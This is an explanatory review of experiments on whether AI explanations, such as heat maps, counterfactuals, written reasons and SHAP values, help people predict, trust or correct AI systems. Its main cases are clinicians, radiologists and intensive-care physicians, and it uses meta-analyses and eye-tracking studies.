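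Besides shifting sideways, real heat maps can also scatter colour across irrelevant areas or consistently favour the wrong kind of feature. Every group had a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether the 70% and 55% maps were merely useless or distracted people from bumps they might otherwise have found.

Many people still failed with perfect maps, even though the rule was simple and all the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. This is not encouraging for more complicated models. But most participants finished in under 15 minutes, and people who work with the same system every day have much longer to learn it.

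### Earlier prediction experiments

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had about 30 students predict the outputs of two neural networks before and after seeing explanations. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were wrong in half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer.

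LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. None of the other four methods clearly helped with either kind of data when Hase and Bansal pooled the results of their two prediction tests. One of these methods, which resembled a counterfactual explanation, showed a series of small edits that would flip the decision. It raised accuracy by 5 points on incomes and lowered it by 2 on reviews, but the margins of error were at least 10 points either way. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Researchers have since applied similar tests to language models' explanations of their own answers, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*.

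Inherently interpretable models have had mixed results too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some could see the model's formula and others couldn't. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and its predictions were practically the same either way.

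In the first two experiments, people who could see the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model, while those who could see the eight-fact formula did worse than people who saw no formula. Seeing a formula also made people less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an imaginary flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. This difference almost vanished when people saw a message saying the flat was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted them from the flat's details. Rudin's case for readable models therefore depends on how much people have to read. The bank's rule about Ben fits in one sentence, but a table of eight weights may be too much for someone in a hurry.

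### Counterfactuals with ranges

A single counterfactual might be that a model would value a house €50,000 lower if it had 110 square metres of living space instead of 130. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 105 to 115 square metres, so the reader learns about more than one point. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared the two with SHAP values and with no explanation. Their 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices with help from an AI.

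In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the AI's estimate and any explanation before giving their own. Only those with interval counterfactuals came significantly closer to the true price than the group without explanations. Those with single counterfactuals also did somewhat better than that group, but the difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance. The differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant, so the data don't establish Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are superior to the other types.

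The next 20 rounds tested whether participants could predict the AI. They saw only the facts about a house and guessed both its price and the AI's estimate. They then learned the answers and saw the explanation. No group was better than another at either guess. Intervals may help people use an estimate they can see, but there is no sign here that intervals help people predict the AI's next estimate.

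In a final stage, participants chose whether to estimate each price themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when participants had all the facts about the house. Röber and colleagues treat this as a sign of trust. They didn't vary how accurate the AI was, so it isn't clear whether people would have trusted a less accurate one just as much.

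### The illusion of explanatory depth

In the experiment with the curves, 59% of the people with perfect maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group, although both groups predicted the AI little better than by guessing. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the maps were perfect, and then only modestly. People usually can't check whether an explanation is faithful, so they can't tell whether their sense of understanding is justified.

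People tend to overestimate how well they could explain the workings of everyday objects, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Their participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

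One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts work together, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. A hiring manager who has used a ranking tool for months knows where to click and what a high score means, and she could easily mistake this familiarity for knowledge of how the tool ranks applicants.

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in explainable AI in 2021. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), their participants felt they understood a model after seeing explanations, but predicted its decisions on new cases poorly. As with zips, they rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. An easy safeguard, then, may be to have people predict a few decisions before asking them whether an explanation was clear.

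People can also understand a model better than they think they do. *Better Together?* (2024) cites earlier work in which dense explanations of a model's inner workings improved people's test results but lowered their ratings of their own understanding. Participants in the 2024 study seemed to judge their understanding against the amount of information available, and they knew they hadn't read it all. A designer who relied on such ratings might therefore drop an explanation that helped users.

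### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but adds no information. The idea comes from 1970s experiments in which Langer and colleagues found that people would accept an empty excuse when little was at stake. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether satisfaction ratings can be used to tell such explanations from useful ones.

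The researchers asked 189 people to choose when imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the public pension, to receive the most money over their lives. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but leaves fewer years to collect them. An online calculator supplied the correct ages. After each of ten practice cases, everyone learned the correct age, and two of the three groups also got an explanation. If the answer was 70, the placebic explanation was only that claiming at 70 would pay the most in the long run. The useful explanation, which the researchers call actionable, was that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore wait for higher payments.

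Everyone then answered ten new cases without help. People who had read actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for people who had read no explanations. Yet the two groups with explanations were similarly satisfied with the AI, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

Actionable explanations have a clear benefit only in comparison with placebic ones. Their lead over no explanation could be due to chance when measured in years, although the actionable group did earn significantly higher bonuses for accurate answers. Satisfaction was shown to be equal on only one of three ratings. The other two, which covered the practice session and how much the explanations had helped, showed neither a difference nor equality. Empty explanations also don't always please people, since those who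 got placebic explanations were no happier with their practice than those who got none.

The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Participants were trying to find the best age, not to predict a program, but the two tasks were equivalent because the calculator's answer counted as correct. Neither this experiment nor the one with the curves shows how people would have done with an AI that made mistakes.

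This makes newer results that rest on ratings alone hard to interpret. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME, once alone and once with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the written explanation, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven charts, and people who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

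Truss and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict a decision, answer a question about a chart or spot an error. They acknowledge that the text may have given people an illusion of understanding, and they recommend such tests for high-stakes uses. They also had no group that read an uninformative text of the same length, so they can't separate the effect of the explanations' content from the effect of their confident tone.

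Some of the texts did more than explain, because the instructions asked the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a heat map of a faulty circuit board, it added that such maps had raised inspectors' rate of finding defects from 82% to 93%. That is a reason to trust heat maps, but it doesn't help anyone read this one. Perceived understanding rose the most for the circuit board. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, a difference that could be due to chance, so many of them may have skimmed it.

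### Where to look and what to look for

Faithfulness may not be all that matters in an explanation, so developers can't assume that raising its score on automatic tests of faithfulness will improve it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, checked whether those scores predict how much heat maps help people. They tested six heat-map methods with 1,150 people, who studied an image classifier's decisions and then predicted new ones without maps.

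In one task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. After three rounds of training, people who had seen maps from the most helpful method predicted the classifier's answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Some methods also helped with two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, but none helped with two similar species of fox. The methods' faithfulness scores didn't predict how much they helped, and the methods that helped least had some of the highest scores.

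This is consistent with the curve experiment, because Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the colour, while Colin and colleagues compared methods whose maps also differed in appearance and complexity. Large errors in position clearly do harm. Among maps that highlight roughly the right place, being easy to read may well matter more than a slightly higher faithfulness score.

Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps failed with the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. When a map highlights the snow behind a husky, its meaning is almost obvious, but a highlighted fox's ear could mean that the classifier responds to the ear's length, colour or shape. They found that maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, which fits this account, although three tasks are too few to settle it. The curves posed the same difficulty,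 because even with a perfect map people had to work out that the peaks and valleys mattered.

A faithful heat map therefore shows the reader where to look but leaves her to interpret what she sees. Suppose April receives one for her two-column CV, which lists her intensive-care experience on the right. The map colours a few lines in the left column and nothing in the right, because the software dropped the right column before the model ran. She may well conclude that the model received her intensive-care experience and gave it no weight. The map is accurate, but she also needs a sentence telling her that the model never received the right column.

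## Clinicians with heat maps and written reasons for a diagnosis

A doctor who sees a heat map on a chest X-ray already knows which parts of the image matter for the diagnosis, so she might notice when a model relies on the wrong ones. People who predict an AI's answers about unlabelled curves know only what the experiment has taught them. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. This review protects patients only if clinicians recognise bad logic when an explanation reveals it.

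### A model that used age as evidence of pneumonia

In a 2023 randomised study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps would keep biased models from misleading clinicians. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the breathing problem.

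Each clinician was asked to judge two cases without AI, and average accuracy on these was 73.0%. In six more cases, clinicians saw an AI's ratings for the three diseases. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate standard model in three cases and from a deliberately biased model in the other three. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

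*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a summary from the researchers' own University of Michigan, gives an example of the bias. The team trained one model to predict a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age but not a sign of pneumonia. Models can also learn such biases by accident. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, points out that if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn that women have a lower risk.

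The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% that clinicians achieved without AI.

| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models harmed clinicians' diagnoses far more than the standard model improved them, and the heat maps did little to prevent this. With a biased model, clinicians who saw the maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study also doesn't rule out that heat maps undo a good part of the damage. But if the maps had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased models than with the standard one, where they added 1.5 points.

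### Why the heat maps gave no warning

Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heat map and what it means. In the pneumonia example, she has to see that the colour lies on bone and guess that the model is responding to the bone's density, not its shape or position. She then has to remember that low density is common in old age and conclude that the model is using age as evidence of pneumonia. She has to do all this during a case that is already difficult.

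The clinician may also see a plausible medical reason for the highlighting. Ribs cross the lungs on a chest X-ray, so colour around a rib could suggest that the model detected something in the lung behind it. If she already suspects pneumonia, the heat map may seem to confirm it.

A more useful explanation would have told the clinician that the model gives patients over 80 a high risk of pneumonia because of their age. But a heat map describes one patient, and the age rule shows up only when someone compares the model's ratings for many patients. Developers can make that comparison before a hospital starts using the model. A clinician who has seen only three biased ratings has little chance of spotting the pattern.

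### Neurosurgeons and the most faithful of 16 methods

Heat maps can also fail because they are unfaithful to the model. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, tried to avoid this by comparing 16 methods on automatic tests of faithfulness and using the best one, SmoothGrad. They then asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, to grade brain tumours called gliomas from MRI scans. The surgeons chose between glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, and the two grades below it.

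The neurosurgeons gave their own answer for each of 25 scans, then could change it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the heat map. Their average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% after they saw the AI's answer, and 88.5% after they saw the heat map. The last increase could be due to chance.

The AI alone graded 22 of the 25 scans correctly (88%), so the neurosurgeons ended up almost exactly as accurate as the AI. Jin and colleagues found that the neurosurgeons changed their answers only when the AI disagreed with them, which made their decisions more like the AI's. This helped because the AI was usually right. To do clearly better than the AI, the neurosurgeons would have had to recognise its three errors, and the heat maps didn't help them do that.

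Jin and colleagues think this is because the maps gave no reasons and described no clinical features. The neurosurgeons also rated how well each map agreed with their own judgement, on a scale from 0 to 10. In one of the paper's four examples, the AI was right but its map scored only 3.1. In another, the AI was wrong and its map scored 6.7, although the researchers raise a question about the true grade of that tumour. A doctor who judged the AI by how sensible its map looked would have gone wrong in both cases.

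The experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit because there were only three errors. The heat map also always came last, after the neurosurgeons had already answered twice, and they may have been reluctant to change their minds again. Doctors might have used the map more if they had seen it together with the AI's answer.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Written reasons can name the clinical features that a heat map leaves the doctor to identify. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from written reasons in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a few lines about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and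 the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, a language model that can also read images. The first of these saw an answer with either no rationale or a brief one that mostly repeated the case description. The second saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The researchers left all of GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

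| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Agreement with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – |
| Bare answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% (80% counting all five) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the group with step-by-step reasons did significantly better than the group without AI. It also did 7.2 points better than the group with answers alone (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's errors.

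However, the group given step-by-step reasons also received slightly more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and in 15 when it gave a bare answer. One extra correct case could raise a radiologist's score by as much as 5 points, which is most of the 7.2-point advantage. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for this difference. When they adjusted instead for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over bare answers was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

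They also looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues argue that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. The comparison also uses fewer cases, so it could miss a real effect. But it is the fairest comparison of the formats themselves, and it doesn't confirm the main result.

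The figures for wrong advice are the biggest problem for the conclusion that reasons helped radiologists catch errors. Radiologists who read reasons agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw bare answers (30.4% and 30.6%). Reasons look protective only in comparison with the ranked lists, whose readers agreed with the top diagnosis 80.0% of the time when the advice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility.

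Radiologists were also no less likely to agree with a correct GPT-4 diagnosis when the step-by-step reasons for it were wrong. They agreed 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasons were correct. They may not have checked the steps closely, or they may have recognised the right diagnosis from the images and ignored the reasons. With the other two formats, agreement was 9 to 13 percentage points lower when the explanation was wrong. These comparisons are rough because they involve different cases, but they provide no evidence that step-by-step reasons made radiologists more critical.

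The reasons may instead have persuaded radiologists to accept correct answers. That helps when the AI is usually right, and here GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. It would be dangerous with a model like the one that used age as evidence of pneumonia. The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which is much weaker than current models. It also didn't test whether the written steps reflected how the model reached its answers.

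The groups were also small, and 55 of the 156 people who agreed to take part either didn't finish or didn't qualify for the analysis. All three groups of radiologists rated the AI's help as similarly useful, so their opinions would not have shown which format worked best.

### Reasons in dermatologists' own terms

Explanations can also be made easier for doctors to check by basing them on signs that doctors already use. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) trained a model on images in which dermatologists had marked the established visual signs that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. For each new image, the model gives a diagnosis, names the sign it is most confident about and shows where that sign appears.

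In the experiment, 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images, half of them melanomas. They judged the images first with only the AI's diagnosis, and again in a later phase with the explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising melanomas and recognising moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The increase was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half an extra correct answer per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Experience made no clear difference to who benefited.

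The study measured improvement against AI advice alone, because nobody judged the images unaided. The explanations also always came in the second phase, so some of the improvement may be due to practice or to seeing the same images again. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though the cited evidence comes from radiology. Showing half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have largely separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of the order.

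An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no significant gain from a similar system. That system showed every sign it detected, including uncertain ones, and participants also had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. Chanda and colleagues suspect that the extra information and tasks made the explanations harder to use. If they are right, leaving out uncertain signs may help doctors, even though they learn less about the model.

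An explanation can use familiar terms without being faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis. The model predicts the diagnosis and the visual signs through separate outputs, so it could name a sign correctly even if that sign contributed little to the diagnosis. A dermatologist can check whether the sign is there, which may be enough to help with this patient, but she can't tell from the image whether the model relied on it.

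*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and finds some support for them. Heat maps and other attributions improved clinicians' opinions of an AI more often than their decisions. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or familiar medical concepts improved both. The reviewers describe the evidence as "methodologically fragile". They treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however well designed it was.

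### Advice and explanations in the pooled evidence

With both advice and heat maps, the neurosurgeons did 6.0 points better than on their own, but only 0.8 points better than with the advice alone. The first figure matters to a hospital deciding whether to use an AI, and the second to one that already has the AI and is deciding whether to add explanations.

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combines the results of 33 studies in a meta-analysis that keeps these comparisons separate. In the studies, people chose between possible answers, in medicine and other fields. Haag expresses effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points.

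People with AI advice and explanations did better than people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people with AI advice but no explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in the same example. The two figures come from partly different sets of studies, so the difference between them isn't the exact effect of advice, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from the advice.

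Even 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not significantly different from zero. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and narrowly missed significance. An earlier version with about half as many articles, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), also found an effect of 0.09, but it wasn't significant. The estimate has been stable, but it is so close to zero that its significance depends on which studies are included.

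The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that a type may suit one task and not another. For example, imagining how a case could have been different may help someone learn about a system but not choose quickly between two answers.

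An average near zero can also result from some explanations helping and others harming. Results varied considerably between studies, although a few studies produced most of the variation in the comparison with AI advice alone. The meta-analysis excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, as the dermatologists and neurosurgeons did. It also measured only accuracy, but a doctor may want an explanation so that she can tell a patient why she recommends an operation, even if the explanation doesn't change her decision.

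### Doing better than either the doctor or the AI

A stricter test is whether a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone applied this test to 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that, on average, the combination did worse. Combinations tended to pass the test when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fail it when the AI was better. Explanations did not change the overall result.

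This doesn't contradict the finding that advice helps people. A doctor might get 70% of cases right on her own and 80% with advice from an AI that gets 90% right. The advice helps her a lot, but the AI alone would diagnose more patients correctly. Similarly, GPT-4 did better than every group of radiologists, including those given step-by-step reasons.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that the 74 studies gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical study, people had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the studies gave people this feedback in any condition.

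Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that when people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference. This may be because an explanation gives people something to connect with the outcome. A clinician who learned the true diagnoses might notice that the pneumonia model tends to be wrong when its heat map highlights bone, even before she works out why.

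The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only 24 of the 370 results in the reanalysis came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and the range of plausible values for their gain runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes no gain. None of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback. The studies that provided feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks, although the pattern remained when Berger and colleagues adjusted for several study features. In three studies with results for each case, they also found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI over time if they had useful information to learn from.

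Feedback is harder to provide in a hospital than in an experiment. Berger and colleagues note that people learn less when feedback is late or unreliable. A dermatologist may get laboratory results for the moles she removes, but not for those she leaves alone. A clinician who treats a patient for both pneumonia and heart failure may never learn which caused the patient's breathing problem. Hospitals could instead train staff on old cases with known outcomes, including some that the AI got wrong.

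### Trust, responsibility and overreliance

The biased models in the pneumonia study reduced clinicians' accuracy even without explanations, so an AI's advice alone can cause overreliance. An explanation might reduce overreliance by revealing a mistake, or increase it by making the AI seem competent. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, an online experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, suggests that an explanation can do both at once.

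The study's 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. About half also saw SHAP values for the AI's answer. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. Participants never learned how well they were doing.

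The researchers counted harmful switches, from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. Participants made an average of 1.0 harmful and 0.6 helpful switches. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the decisions.

Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings were related to harmful switches. Among people who rated the AI's competence and responsibility equally, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and higher ratings on both were associated with more harmful switches. Multiplying the coefficients for each pair of links gives 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 through competence and 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 through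 responsibility. Together these add 0.428, which outweighs the direct benefit and leaves a total of +0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches overall.

A doctor who reads a clear explanation of an AI's pneumonia diagnosis may notice a flaw in it. But under the proposed mechanism, she may also conclude that a system able to give such an explanation must be reliable. If she feels that the AI shares responsibility for the diagnosis, she has less reason to check it.

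There is much less evidence that the explanations themselves caused more harmful switches. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the participants' opinions of the AI, which they collected after the task. People who had often followed the AI may therefore have rated it as competent to justify doing so. Seeing explanations raised perceived transparency only modestly, with a coefficient of 0.192. Multiplying this by the total of 0.173 gives a tiny effect of about 0.03. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a group of 200.

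The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that people who feel they understand an AI are not necessarily better at rejecting its mistakes. People who found the AI more transparent made more helpful switches overall, with a total coefficient of 0.174, but the total coefficient for harmful switches was almost the same. They seem to have followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

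Estimating car prices also differs greatly from practicing medicine. The participants had no special knowledge and little to lose, while doctors have years of training and are accountable for their decisions. The AI was also unusual in being wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, the same tendency to follow advice would produce more helpful switches and fewer harmful ones, as it did for the neurosurgeons.

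Matschak and colleagues recommend telling users that the final decision is theirs, warning them when an explanation may be imprecise, and having them record their own judgement before they see the AI's explanation. Committing to an answer first may help people notice when the AI's reasons conflict with what they saw. But participants in the car experiment recorded their own answers first and still made more harmful switches than helpful ones. The neurosurgeons also recorded their answers first, and the heat maps still didn't help them find the AI's three errors.

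## Explanations competing for doctors' attention in intensive care

Users have to look at an explanation before it can help them notice an AI's mistake. Experiments on accuracy rarely record whether participants looked, and usually give them little else to do. A doctor in intensive care also has to examine the patient, watch a monitor and answer a nurse. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recreated this setting in a hospital's simulation suite and recorded where 19 physicians looked (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, 2024).

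### Six patients and an AI screen

The physicians had between two months and 14 years of experience in intensive care. Each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A mannequin played the patient, a monitor showed vital signs, and a paper chart held the patient's records. Once the physician had assessed the patient, a researcher playing the nurse asked how much fluid and noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give over the next hour. Too much or too little of either can be fatal.

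After the physician answered, a large screen near the bed showed an AI's recommended doses, and the physician could keep or change the prescription. The AI was fictitious. Its advice was safe for four of the patients, but for the other two the researchers chose extreme overdoses or underdoses.

The screen also showed four explanations at once. One described in words how much better the AI rated its chosen dose than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted effect on the patient's short-term risk of death. A third listed the five facts that counted most, and the fourth listed the three training cases that most influenced the AI. The researchers moved the explanations around the screen between patients so that none always had the best position.

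The physicians wore glasses with one camera facing outwards and one pointing at each eye. The researchers used the recordings to count fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

### Looks at the advice and at the explanations

Physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of this increase to the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but there is no clear sign that they used the explanations to do so.

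The study had too few physicians and unsafe cases (two per physician) to rule out a real increase. The rise from 75 to 94 is 25%, compared with 37% for the screen as a whole. A larger study might well find that physicians turn to explanations when a dose worries them.

The explanations also had little chance of helping. For each patient, they were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, because varying their quality would have required more groups of physicians. And the unsafe doses were so extreme that a physician who had just chosen a dose herself could probably see something was wrong without reading the explanation. An explanation might be more useful when a dose is only slightly too high.

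Afterwards, the physicians rated the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. Their ratings for each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. The training cases scored only 1.4, yet they drew more looks for their size than any other explanation. They also contained a lot of text, which people look at for longer than a simple chart, so long looks may reflect the amount of reading rather than interest.

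### Explanations that people barely read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found by accident that people may read little of them. Participants used data on grades, family background and tuition debts to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. The task's stated aim was to direct extra help to students at risk.

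The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation. The others saw which facts had most influenced the prediction, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told people to choose the wrong answer. They meant it to identify people who weren't taking the task seriously, but 87% of those who received it didn't follow it. A few may have read it and thought it was a mistake, but most probably never saw it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

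Spillner and colleagues first concluded that hardly anyone had engaged with the task, but they changed their minds after comparing quick and slow answers. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. Accuracy also rose from 65.5% before people saw the AI's prediction to 72.3% afterwards. The researchers now think that a glance often gives people what they need. They also think the hidden instruction was a poor test, because it appeared in the easiest case in the set, where everyone who received it had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them.

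When the AI agreed with people's first answer, they spent 54% as long on their final answer as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it fails when the person and the AI make the same mistake. For example, if both underestimate students from poor families, the explanation might reveal the bias, but the person has no reason to read it.

The accuracy figures also support the glance theory less than they seem to. Quick answers probably came from easy cases, which people would have got right anyway. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so people could have reached 72.3% accuracy by glancing at its prediction and ignoring the explanation.

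Longer reading didn't necessarily help people judge the AI. They spent about four times as long looking at text explanations as at predictions with no explanation. But when text accompanied a prediction that contradicted their first answer, people with no experience of AI switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. People with experience did somewhat better, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. These figures come from small subgroups that the researchers explored after the fact, so they are only suggestive.

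### Attention as a budget

Reading an explanation can still be worthwhile for someone who wants to understand a system. In the doctoral thesis *Is explanation the cure?*, Wang (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment with a program that recommends films. Explanations that gave both the reason for a recommendation and an account of how the program works drew more looks than explanations that gave only one. People who looked longer understood the program better, both in their own opinion and on a test, but they didn't trust it more.

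But reading explanations takes time from a doctor's other work. Suppose a medical AI is wrong in one case out of 20 and each explanation takes 30 seconds to read. A doctor who reads all 20 explanations spends ten minutes for the chance to catch one error. If only half of the errors show up in the explanations, she spends an average of 20 minutes for each error she catches. She might catch more errors by spending that time with her patients.

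Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, examined where this time comes from. Their 16 participants were hospital staff, mostly ward managers who plan nurses' shifts. An AI proposed six changes to a plan for 22 nurses, such as giving someone a day off, and the participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with brief explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without.

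| Part of the screen | Median share of looking time without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice (and any explanations) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Shift plan | 71.2% | 63.5% |

The average time spent on the shift plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, while the time on the advice rose from 28 to 42 seconds, though these changes were less reliable than the changes in shares. The total time for the plan, the advice and a list of broken scheduling rules was about 162 seconds in both versions, as if people had a fixed amount of attention.

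Participants accepted about 4.5 of the six changes with or without explanations, and three of them never noticed the explanations. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations "substituted for" independent checking and merely reassured people. This is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Any text added to a screen will draw some looks. Participants may also have learned from the explanations what to look for, and so needed less time to find it in the plan. The researchers didn't score whether accepting each change was a good decision, so the lost 20 seconds may have done no harm.

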